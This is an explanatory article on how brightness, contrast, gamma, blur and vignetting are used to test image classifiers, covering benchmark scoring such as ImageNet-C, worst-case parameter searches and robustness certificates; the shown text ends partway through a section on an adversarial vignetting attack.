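# Brightness, blur and vignetting as tests of image classifiers, and why robustness to them is hard to certify

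## What brightness changes, blur and vignetting do to an image

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "car" or "lakeside". Developers mostly train and score classifiers on clean photographs. A classifier that labels a clean photograph correctly can fail on the same scene when the picture is too dark, out of focus or shaded toward the corners. Researchers use these three kinds of damage to test robustness. A robust classifier should return the same label when the picture changes but its subject does not. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, attribute part of the problem to the source of the training pictures. ImageNet, a large labelled collection used in much of the field, holds photographs that people chose to upload to a sharing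 site, and people tend to choose good ones.

Some researchers want to go beyond testing and prove that no amount of darkening or blurring within a stated range can change the label a classifier gives a particular picture. How easy this is to prove depends to a surprising degree on the exact formula used to darken or blur the image.

### Pixels, labels and parameters

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Files commonly store each number as an integer from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and dividing by 255 scales them to the interval $[0,1]$. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Listing all the numbers in order gives a vector $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, $d$ is 150,528. A classifier is a function $h$ from these vectors to a finite set of labels. A neural network classifier computes a probability for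 each label, and $h(x)$ is the label with the highest probability.

A transformation $\phi$ takes an image $x$ and a parameter $\theta$ and returns another image, $\phi(x,\theta)$. In *TSS*, a paper on proving robustness to such transformations, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) stress how few numbers $\theta$ contains. A brightness shift and a Gaussian blur each need one.

One row of five pixels, alternately dark and light, will do for all the examples below: 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2.

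### Brightness, contrast and gamma

The simplest brightness change adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, giving $x+b$. With $b = 0.3$, a dark pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.5. A light pixel would go from 0.8 to 1.1, but the maximum value is 1 (white), so the software clips it to 1.

Changing contrast multiplies pixel values by a constant. Szeliski (2022), in the textbook chapter *Image processing*, combines contrast and brightness as $ax+b$, where the gain $a$ sets contrast and the bias $b$ sets brightness. Li and colleagues write the gain as $e^k$, so that it is positive for every real $k$ and $k=0$ leaves contrast unchanged. They also add the bias before multiplying, which gives $e^k(x+b)$. The terms vary between papers. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) uses "brightness" for the pure multiplication $kx$ and "contrast" for $kx+q$, so two papers that report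 results for "brightness" may have tested different transformations.

Multiplying pixel values models a camera's exposure better than adding a constant $b$ does. According to *Computational photography*, a later chapter of Szeliski's textbook, aperture and shutter speed multiply the incoming light, and the sensor's electronic gain multiplies it again. Before saving a JPEG file, the camera also applies a nonlinear curve, roughly by raising each value to the power $1/2.2$. If a pixel stores $L^{1/2.2}$ for an amount of light $L$, then doubling the light multiplies the stored value by $2^{1/2.2}$, or about 1.37. So a longer exposure still multiplies the stored values, apart from the effects of clipping and other processing. Adding $b$ looks more like haze, because it turns black grey. Szeliski warns that adding the same $b$ to all three colour channels can also shift a pixel's hue and saturation.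 The advantage of $x+b$ is its very simple algebra, which makes proofs much easier.

A third transformation, gamma correction, bends the brightness scale by replacing each pixel value $x$ with $x^\gamma$. It leaves black and white unchanged and moves every value between them. A mid-grey of 0.5 falls to 0.25 at $\gamma = 2$ and rises to 0.71 at $\gamma = 0.5$. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tests illumination by varying $\gamma$. Conventions differ here too, since some texts write the exponent as $1/\gamma$, so that a gamma above 1 brightens the image.

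### Blur

In a blurred picture every pixel is a weighted average of the original pixels around it. The optical reason is that one spot on the sensor has gathered light from several neighbouring points of the scene, because the lens was out of focus or because something moved while the shutter was open. The weights form a small grid $K$, the kernel, and the operation is convolution:

$$(x * K)(i,j) = \sum_{k,l} x(i-k,\,j-l)\,K(k,l).$$

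The weights add up to 1, so away from the borders blur leaves the average brightness as it was.

Different causes give different kernels. As Vasiljevic and colleagues explain, an out-of-focus lens spreads each point into a small image of its own aperture, typically a disc, and the disc grows with the object's distance from the plane of focus. Steady motion gives a straight line of equal weights. A shaking hand gives a wandering path, which they imitated with 100 random curves. A box kernel, with equal weights over a square, is the plain moving average. The kernel in *TSS* is the Gaussian,

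$$G_\alpha(k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\alpha}}\,e^{-k^2/(2\alpha)},$$

where $k$ is the distance in pixels and $\alpha$ the squared radius. One pass along the rows and another along the columns produce a round two-dimensional blur. Many papers quote the standard deviation $\sigma$ instead, and $\alpha=\sigma^2$. The three blur strengths in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), $\sigma$ = 0.5, 1 and 2, are therefore $\alpha$ = 0.25, 1 and 4.

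That paper treats Gaussian blur as an approximation of both defocus and motion blur, but the approximation is rough. A defocus disc has a sharp edge and motion blur has a direction, while the Gaussian has neither. Most experiments also apply one kernel to the whole image, although in a real photograph a face may be sharp and the wall behind it blurred.

Blurring the row of five pixels with the small kernel (¼, ½, ¼) changes the second pixel to ¼·0.2 + ½·0.8 + ¼·0.2 = 0.5. The darker middle pixel also becomes ¼·0.8 + ½·0.2 + ¼·0.8 = 0.5, so the stripes disappear. The first pixel has no left-hand neighbour, so the software must supply a value for one, which is called padding. The first pixel becomes 0.30 if the padding is black, 0.35 if it repeats the end pixel, and 0.50 if it reflects the row about the end pixel. Black padding therefore darkens the edges of a blurred image slightly, as vignetting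 does.

### Vignetting

Vignetting is the darkening of a photograph toward its edges. *AVA* (Tian, Juefei-Xu et al., 2021) models it as $x \odot V$, which multiplies each pixel of the image $x$ by a factor in the array $V$ that shrinks with distance from the centre. The paper distinguishes three physical causes. In mechanical vignetting, an outside object, such as a lens hood, blocks part of the slanting light. In optical vignetting, the lens elements block it, because they leave a narrower opening for light from the side than for light from straight ahead. Natural vignetting involves no blocking. Digital sensors add a fourth cause, pixel vignetting, in which the walls of the light-collecting wells shade light arriving at a steep angle (Goldman and Chen, 2005, *Vignette and Exposure Calibration and Compensation*).

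Natural vignetting follows, more or less, the cosine-fourth law. If $E_0$ is the light at the centre of the image and $\beta$ the angle between the lens axis and the ray to some other point, that point receives

$$E = E_0\cos^4\beta.$$

The four cosines come from geometry. Suppose a small patch emits light toward a parallel patch along a ray tilted by $\beta$. Each patch appears smaller from the other by a factor of $\cos\beta$, which gives two of the cosines. The tilted ray is also longer than the straight one by a factor of $1/\cos\beta$, and light intensity falls with the square of distance, which gives the other two. About 87% of the light is left at 15° and 56% at 30°.

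Gardner (1947) sets out this geometry in *Validity of the Cosine-Fourth-Power Law of Illumination* mainly to show where the law fails. For most photographic lenses, the law is only an approximation. With the diaphragm behind the lens and an aperture of f/2, the light at 40° exceeds the prediction by 7.6%, and a lens with the right kind of barrel distortion would light the whole field evenly. Gardner uses "vignetting" only for blocked light, so in that paper the law holds "in the absence of vignetting".

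The array $V$ in *AVA* contains the same law in other letters. Its main factor is

$$\frac{1}{\left(1+(R/f)^2\right)^2},$$

with $R$ the distance of a pixel from the centre and $f$ the focal length in the same units. Since $R/f=\tan\beta$ and $1+\tan^2\beta = 1/\cos^2\beta$, this is $\cos^4\beta$ again. Tian and colleagues multiply it by a factor that falls in a straight line with $R$ and by another for a tilted camera, which makes four adjustable numbers in all. In the five-pixel row, with $f$ at 4 pixels (absurdly short, but so is the row), the main factor is 1 in the middle, 0.89 one pixel out and 0.64 at the ends. An end pixel drops from 0.2 to 0.13.

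The abrupt form of vignetting is a circular mask, with $V=1$ inside a circle and $V=0$ outside. A lens can produce this effect when the sensor extends beyond the disc of light it projects, leaving the corners black. A hood too long for the lens can also black them out. In robustness research, people more often apply the mask deliberately in software, because a disc covers the same region after it is rotated about its center. The largest circle that fits in a square image leaves out $1-\pi/4$ of the area, about 21%.

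| Change | Formula | Setting | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $x+b$ | $b=0.3$ | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 |
| Contrast | $e^k x$ | $e^k=0.5$ | 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Gamma | $x^\gamma$ | $\gamma=2$ | 0.04, 0.64, 0.04, 0.64, 0.04 |
| Blur | $x*K$ | ¼, ½, ¼, reflected ends | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Gradual vignette | $x\odot V$ | $f=4$ pixels | 0.13, 0.71, 0.20, 0.71, 0.13 |
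| Circular mask | $x\odot V$ | radius 1 pixel | 0.00, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 |

### What each change destroys

All the changes in the table except blur are *photometric*, meaning that a pixel's new value depends on its own old value and, for vignetting, on its position. Blur is *filtering*, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Szeliski makes much the same distinction between point operators and neighbourhood operators.

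In exact arithmetic, almost every photometric change can be undone by subtracting $b$, dividing by $e^k$ or $V$, or taking the $\gamma$-th root. Detail is lost when the results are clipped or rounded to fit the number format. With $b=0.3$, every pixel that started at 0.7 or above is clipped to 1, which erases any detail in a bright sky. Rounding loses detail in darkened images. Multiplying an 8-bit picture by 0.1 leaves about 26 of its 256 grey levels, and brightening it again spreads those levels out without restoring the ones between. The circular mask can't be undone outside its circle, even in exact arithmetic, but it loses nothing inside. Real photographs taken at dusk also have noise in the shadows, which the formulas leave out, so darkening a clean daylight picture in software is probably a gentler test than using a real dusk photograph.

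Blur removes fine detail (edges and textures) and keeps the broad shapes. The detail can be lost completely. With the small kernel above, the striped row, the same row with dark and light exchanged, and a row of uniform grey all become 0.5 throughout, so no later processing can recover which one was the input. In theory a Gaussian never fully erases a pattern, but one with $\sigma=2$ shrinks such stripes to less than a thousandth of their height, and an 8-bit pixel cannot record a step smaller than 1/255. Vasiljevic and colleagues accordingly describe deblurring as an ill-posed problem that is harder when the kernel is unknown.

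### Three questions about a classifier

An *average-case test* measures how accurate a classifier is on typical degraded images. The tester fixes a few settings, applies them to a whole set of labelled pictures and counts the correct answers. The 2026 paper with three blur strengths uses this kind of test, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracy under perturbation alongside ordinary accuracy for classifiers built on CLIP and DINO v2, two large general-purpose image models. The result holds for the settings and pictures tested, but need not hold for settings in between or for those an opponent chooses.

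For each picture, a *worst-case search* looks through an allowed range $S$ for a parameter that makes the classifier fail. The search can be random. In Li and colleagues, an attacker who changes brightness at random within ±40% lowers a strong ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Tian and colleagues instead adjust their vignetting parameters step by step in the direction that increases the network's error. If a search succeeds, the altered picture proves that the classifier can fail within $S$. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the classifier is robust on that picture, because the parameters are continuous and trying a thousand brightness levels leaves infinitely many untried.

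Can failure be ruled out over the whole range? That takes a *certificate*, a proof that

$$h(\phi(x,\theta)) = h(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in S.$$

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) states the general requirement that a classifier give the same label to every image a perturbation can generate. Some certificates are unconditional, while others rely on random samples and hold only with a stated high probability. Both kinds show only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a classifier that labels everything "cat" would earn a certificate for every image. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof also succeeds.

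A search for failures gives an upper bound on how many pictures a classifier labels correctly across the whole range of alterations, and a proof gives a lower bound. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly, a search finds alterations that make it mislabel 25 of those, and a prover certifies 50. The classifier then labels between 50 and 65 pictures correctly across the whole range, with 15 unresolved.

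Much of the theory of certificates developed around *norm-bounded perturbations*, in which the attacker may add any array $\delta$ to the image as long as its size, measured by a norm, stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.1 to all five pixels of the row has size 0.1 in the first and about 0.22 in the second. Unlike in a brightness change or blur, each pixel may change independently. The 2026 paper on binarized networks includes a small example of this contrast, in which something covers part of a picture. In one version, every covered pixel takes its own value within a bound. In the other, all of them share a single value, which leaves far fewer images to check. A brightness shift is like the second version, because a single value determines the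 change to all 150,528 numbers in the image. That value can be large, however, so guarantees for small $\varepsilon$ do not simply carry over.

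## Accuracy on fixed sets of degraded images, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 two groups measured the average accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks on blurred images. One group, Dodge and Karam (2016), tested four networks in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of the 1,000 classes. They applied nine strengths of Gaussian blur, with $\sigma$ from 1 to 9, and lowered contrast in steps by blending each picture with grey. All four networks lost accuracy quickly under blur but were resilient to lower contrast. At $\sigma=2$, one of them, VGG-16, misclassified a Persian cat as a toy poodle. Dodge and Karam suspect that the networks rely on textures, which blur removes. The blurred and sharp pictures of the cat produced nearly the same responses in VGG-16's first layer but very different responses in its last convolutional layer.

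Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested VGG-16, using blur kernels closer to those of a real camera, and then tried to recover the lost accuracy. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable. It was 90.9% on sharp pictures, 81.5% after defocus with a disc of radius 4 pixels, and 61.0% with a radius of 8. The larger disc's diameter is only about 4% of the picture's shorter side, which was 384 pixels when they applied the blur.

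Those numbers also depend on how the pictures are resized. The 61.0% accuracy comes from shrinking the blurred pictures to 256 pixels before classifying them. Enlarging them to 512 pixels instead widens the blur, and accuracy drops to 22.5%, although accuracy on sharp pictures is the same at both sizes.

### How much retraining recovered

The network might have failed because blur had removed the information needed to classify the images, or because its training set had contained very few blurred images. To distinguish between these explanations, Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 (briefly continued its training) on several mixtures of images. Three passes through the training set were enough. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent.

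| Test images | Original network | Tuned on sharp and defocus, radii 2 to 8 | Tuned on defocus radius 8 only | Tuned on sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

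Mixed defocus training recovered 26 of the 30 points lost at radius 8, with almost no loss of accuracy on sharp pictures, so the blurred images still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The network tuned only on heavy blur could barely classify sharp photographs. Training on defocus also helped with camera shake, but it made the network slightly worse on straight horizontal motion blur, which smears detail in only one direction.

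Deblurring the images first did no better than retraining the network. On a subset of the images, the original network reached 87.0% after a good deblurring method was applied with the exact blur kernel, while the mixed-tuned network reached 87.2% on the blurred images themselves. Deblurring took about four minutes per image. Retraining helped less with segmentation, where a network has to outline each object. Overlap with the correct outlines fell from 70.0% to 23.1% at a blur radius of 8, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%.

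A decade later, the pattern looks much the same in newer architectures. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on Gaussian blur raised accuracy on new blurred images, especially when the training blur was strong, but barely changed accuracy on noisy images.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

The 2016 groups each chose their own images, kernels and strengths, so nobody could compare their results directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard set, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for a total of 3.75 million test images.

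Four of the types are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom (as when the camera moves quickly toward its subject) and frosted glass. The benchmark groups brightness with weather, because it varies with daylight, and contrast with digital corruptions such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Gaussian blur is one of four extra corruptions that developers may use for tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the main 15, since the benchmark should measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

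Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the scoring divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

AlexNet's error on defocus blur, averaged over the five levels, is 82.0%. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, has a corruption error of 75% there. Multiplying the two gives ResNet-50's own average error:

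$$0.75 \times 82.0\% = 61.5\%.$$

The same calculation gives ResNet-50 error rates of $0.57 \times 56.5\% = 32.2\%$ for brightness and $0.71 \times 85.3\% = 60.6\%$ for contrast. Its error rate on clean images is 23.9%, so brightness raised it by about 8 percentage points, defocus blur by 38 and contrast by 37.

The contrast figure seems to conflict with Dodge and Karam's finding that their networks were resilient to lower contrast, probably because ImageNet-C's contrast levels are harsher on average. A severity level is only an index from 1 to 5, so level 3 of contrast need not be physically as strong as level 3 of brightness. Any claim that networks handle one kind of damage better than another therefore depends partly on the levels chosen.

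Averaging the corruption errors over all 15 types gives the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is 76.7% for ResNet-50. That looks like a clear improvement on AlexNet, but a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures will usually make fewer on damaged ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each network's clean error before dividing. For defocus this gives

$$\frac{61.5 - 23.9}{82.0 - 43.5} \approx 0.98,$$

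so blur cost ResNet-50 nearly as many points as it had cost AlexNet. Over all 15 corruptions the relative score is 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Three years of progress had made networks more accurate without making them degrade more gracefully. These scores are now history, but papers still use the test set and the formula.

### No vignetting in the standard suites

ImageNet-C does not include vignetting, either among its 15 main corruptions or among the four extras. Nor do its best-known successors fill the gap.

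Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ (read "C-bar") from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They include checkerboards, sparkles and several kinds of noise, but not vignetting. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses scene depth to imitate near and far focus. Its lighting changes are a camera flash and shadows from lights placed away from the camera.

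OpticsBench omits vignetting, although it models lens faults. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built it from the blur kernels of astigmatism, coma and other aberrations, and matched their sizes to ImageNet-C's defocus discs. Across 70 networks, they found that accuracy on disc blur only weakly predicted accuracy on these more realistic shapes. They treat each small picture as a patch cut from a larger photograph, apply one kernel throughout, and scale the kernel to preserve the total light. This design can't produce vignetting, which darkens an image towards its corners.

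The closest test to vignetting is the "luminance checkerboard" in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. It tests local changes in brightness, but with hard edges that no lens produces.

A good score on any of these suites is therefore not direct evidence that a classifier tolerates vignetting. Mild vignetting is common enough in ordinary photographs that large training sets presumably contain plenty of it, and a network that tolerates a uniform brightness change may well tolerate a gentle radial one. This reasoning does not extend to a hard black circle. Without a standard vignetting test, researchers must choose their own images and strengths of the effect, so accuracy figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

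### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent models usually lose much less accuracy to brightness changes than to blur. The table gives the loss in percentage points. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and "zero-shot" means it classifies from the class names without further training. A linear probe trains only a simple final layer on top of a fixed model.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) and *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) do not test classification in the strict sense. Their models answer questions about a picture or a video.

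| Source | Models and task | Loss to blur | Loss to brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | defocus 10.3 | 3.6 |
| *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* | DINO v2 ViT-g/14, linear probe | defocus 7.1 | 3.3 |
| *VLM-RobustBench* | 9 models, questions about images | mild glass blur 8.1 | strong darkening 1.6 |
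| *GRAPE-Bench* | 23 open models, questions about videos | defocus 14.1, motion 7.1 | overexposure 5.7 |

The first two rows imply clean accuracies of 92.0% and 94.1%, which fit Food101, a collection of food photographs that the paper also uses, better than ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-C itself can be much lower. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies for CLIP of 55.0% under brightness, 24.1% under defocus and 17.6% under contrast. Two papers from the same month therefore put CLIP's accuracy under defocus at 81.7% and 24.1%. The pictures and classes differ, and probably the blur strength and model size as well, so a figure for CLIP under blur means very little without those settings.

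*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the architecture of the image encoder also strongly affected sensitivity to blur. CLIP dates from 2021, so its scores in these recent papers probably understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

A small loss of accuracy on question answering can be more serious than it looks, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore also tests each model without the image. If a model scores 60% without the image and 80% with it, blur that lowers the score by 8 points removes 40% of the 20 points the image added.

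### What a fixed test set leaves open

ImageNet-C's published averages don't measure how many images a classifier classifies correctly at all five brightness levels. A model that scores 80% at each level may fail on the same fifth of the images every time, in which case it classifies 80% of them correctly at all five levels. If it instead fails on a different, non-overlapping fifth at each level, it classifies none of them correctly at all five.

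Predicted labels also change between nearby strengths of a degradation, which a test at five levels can miss. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second set, ImageNet-P, of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. By their figures, ResNet-50 changes its label between neighbouring frames about 3% of the time as brightness drifts and about 6% of the time as motion blur builds up. The brightness rate averages nearly one label change over the 30 steps of a sequence, though the changes probably cluster in difficult pictures. A worst-case search looks for the strengths at which a given picture's label changes.

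The average also depends on which pictures go into it. Broad benchmarks contain many questions whose answers hardly change under any corruption, and these pull every model's loss toward zero. *BENCH-C*, a test set introduced in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), keeps the questions on which models differ. This makes it more sensitive, but its scores no longer reflect performance on a typical picture.

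A third weakness is that training can prepare a network for a test corruption even when that corruption is kept out of the training set. Developers routinely add altered copies of pictures to the training set, a practice called augmentation. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small pictures with augmentations that did not include motion blur, and the ones trained on shifted and rotated copies still did much better on motion blur. The method overlays several copies, and a picture laid over a shifted copy of itself looks blurred.

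To measure the effect, they represented each transformation by the average change it makes in a network's last hidden layer, then calculated the distance from each test corruption to the nearest training augmentation. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, shorter distances went with lower error. The rank correlation was 0.86 for motion blur, 0.83 for defocus and 0.66 for contrast. It was only 0.27 for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between pictures.

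ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ uses corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, tuned so that an ordinary ResNet-50 has about the same error rate on both sets. Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise in square patches, had cut the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on the new set it cut the error only from 57.7% to 56.6%. AugMix, which blends several simple transformations, kept more of its advantage, with an error of 52.4% on the new set. The progress on ImageNet-C was therefore partly general and partly the result of training on images that happened to resemble the test images.

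Keeping the test's kinds of damage out of training fails for models trained on pictures from the web. *LAION-C* shows blurred and compressed photographs from LAION, a huge web collection, that look much like ImageNet-C's. On a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, large models lose little accuracy even at high severity, and the benchmark no longer separates them well. Training on such photographs contaminates the result if the test is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar damage, but it isn't a problem for an engineer who only wants a classifier that works on blurred photographs.

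### Why an average may be the right measure

Defenders of average-case testing start from how cameras are used. Dodge and Karam argue that a network is unlikely to meet noise chosen to fool it, and much more likely to meet ordinary faults of focus, transmission or storage. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the quantity of interest as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(h(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

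the chance that classifier $h$ labels a picture correctly when both the picture and the corruption $c$ turn up as often as they do in the world. For someone sorting holiday photographs this is the right number. A rare brightness level at which one picture fails hardly affects it.

The argument is sound, but ImageNet-C only roughly estimates that quantity. It weights all severity levels equally, and its mean score weights all corruption types equally after dividing by AlexNet's errors, whereas a real camera has its own mix of faults. Müller and colleagues note that the larger blur kernels exceed the blur expected across a whole photograph, though small, distant objects such as pedestrians can be blurred that severely.

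ImageNet-C can also underestimate how well a classifier will perform in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that the benchmark tests a model as if it had no information about a corruption, even after it has processed many images with that corruption. A camera with a slightly misfocused lens, for example, produces the same blur in every picture. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages collected during training, and an engineer can recompute those averages from the camera's own pictures without any labels. Mintun and colleagues cite earlier work in which this adjustment alone reduced the error on corrupted images. The usual ImageNet-C score doesn't include this improvement because it is measured on a network frozen before the test.

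## Searching for the worst brightness, blur or vignette

Some researchers still test at a few fixed brightness levels. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), for example, tests chest X-ray models at factors of 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2, and a model that passes at all four could still fail at 0.8. Since 2017 several groups have run worst-case searches instead. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, a search program tries to solve

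$$\max_{\theta\in S} J(\phi(x,\theta),y),$$

where the loss $J$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. If the altered picture gets a wrong label, researchers call it an adversarial example.

### Early searches, 2017 and 2018

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran three networks on the same task, so that nobody had to label the altered pictures. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Starting from a picture to which all three give the label $c$, the program picks one network $j$ and changes the picture to increase

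$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to $c$, and $f_n$ is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The last term raises "neuron coverage", the share of neurons that the tests activate.

In the lighting version, the program may only add the same amount to every pixel. It computes the gradient $G$, which lists how fast the objective rises with each pixel, then brightens the picture if the mean of $G$ is positive and darkens it if the mean is negative. That is the right rule for a search over one number $b$, because, clipping aside,

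$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\text{obj}(x+b)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}G_i=d\cdot\text{mean}(G).$$

Changing only the lighting in 2,000 ImageNet pictures produced between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements among three networks, depending on which one was under test. In one driving example, a slightly darker frame made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The counts don't measure how much the lighting had to change in each picture, which makes them less alarming, since almost any group of networks will disagree about a nearly black picture. The method also can't detect a mistake that all three networks share.

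*DeepTest* (Yuchi Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) searched for errors in three steering networks. It added 10 to 100 grey levels to every pixel, multiplied contrast by 1.2 to 3.0, or applied one of four blur filters. It also used rotations and other geometric changes, and could combine two random changes and keep the result if neuron coverage rose. The brightness and contrast settings only brightened the picture or stretched its contrast, so none resembled dusk.

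The correct steering angle should barely depend on the light, so the tool counted an error when the squared deviation from the human driver's angle exceeded $\lambda$ times the network's average squared error on the original pictures. At $\lambda=5$ it found 144 errors from brightness, 43 from contrast and 41 from blur. The total over all seven kinds of simple change falls from 23,391 at $\lambda=1$ to 330 at $\lambda=5$ and 3 at $\lambda=10$. The tool also discarded any setting that changed a network's average squared error by more than 0.03. This rule makes sense for large rotations, which can change the correct angle, but for brightness it removes the settings that increase the error most.

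Both tools searched for higher neuron coverage as well as the worst setting. In one trial on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found that the coverage term made the altered pictures more varied but cut the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites later doubts about whether raising coverage is a meaningful goal.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, ignored coverage and searched only for a wrong label. They converted each picture to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers. They added one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation. They did not change value, which is the component a brightness shift would change. The program tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per picture, widening the saturation range as it went.

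Under attack, a VGG16 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network misclassified more than 14% of the pictures on the first try. A network trained to resist small pixel noise scored only 8.4%. Training on randomly colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four points.

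### Random, grid and gradient search

*Random search* draws settings from the allowed range. If a fraction $p$ of the range fools the network on a given picture, $k$ independent draws find a failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Ten draws succeed 89% of the time when $p$ is 20%, but only about 10% of the time when $p$ is 1%.

*Grid search* tries evenly spaced settings. With one parameter, it can't miss a failing interval wider than the spacing. For example, 31 brightness shifts from −0.4 to 0.4 lie 0.027 apart, or about seven grey levels in an 8-bit picture, so the search can miss only failing intervals narrower than that. If the shift must be a whole number of grey levels, there are only 511 possibilities, from −255 to 255, and a program can try them all to prove whether any of them causes a failure.

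The number of trials in a grid search grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 31 values per parameter, the search takes 961 trials for two parameters and 923,521 for four. If every number in a 224-by-224 colour picture can vary separately, allowing just two values for each gives $2^{150{,}528}$ combinations. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes that kind of search as demanding because it has very many dimensions and separate peaks.

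*Gradient search* can handle many dimensions because it follows the slope of the loss uphill, but it can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one. It also needs access to the network's internals, while random and grid search need only its outputs.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared the three methods in a search over three parameters: a rotation of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% in two directions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

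| Search | Effort per picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 1 trial | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 200 steps | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 10 trials | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid | 775 trials | 2.8 | 31.4 |

In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, two hundred gradient steps did no better than a single random guess. When they plotted the loss against the parameters, they found many low peaks, and the angles that fooled a network on a given picture often fell into several separate ranges. They did not test brightness, blur or vignetting, and the loss may well vary more smoothly with those parameters, since a brightness shift doesn't move any pixels. Still, a gradient-only search over a few parameters is worth checking against a grid search.

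### The adversarial vignetting attack

Tian and colleagues did use gradient search for vignetting. Their darkening array is $V=A\odot G\odot T$, where the illumination factor $A=1/(1+(R/f)^2)^2$ is the cosine-fourth law, $G=1-\alpha R$ is the straight-line factor, and $T$ is the tilt factor, which depends on the angles $\tau$ and $\chi$. In the five-pixel row, with $f=4$ pixels, $\alpha=0.1$ and no tilt, $V$ at each end is $0.64\times0.8=0.51$, so an end pixel drops from 0.2 to 0.10.

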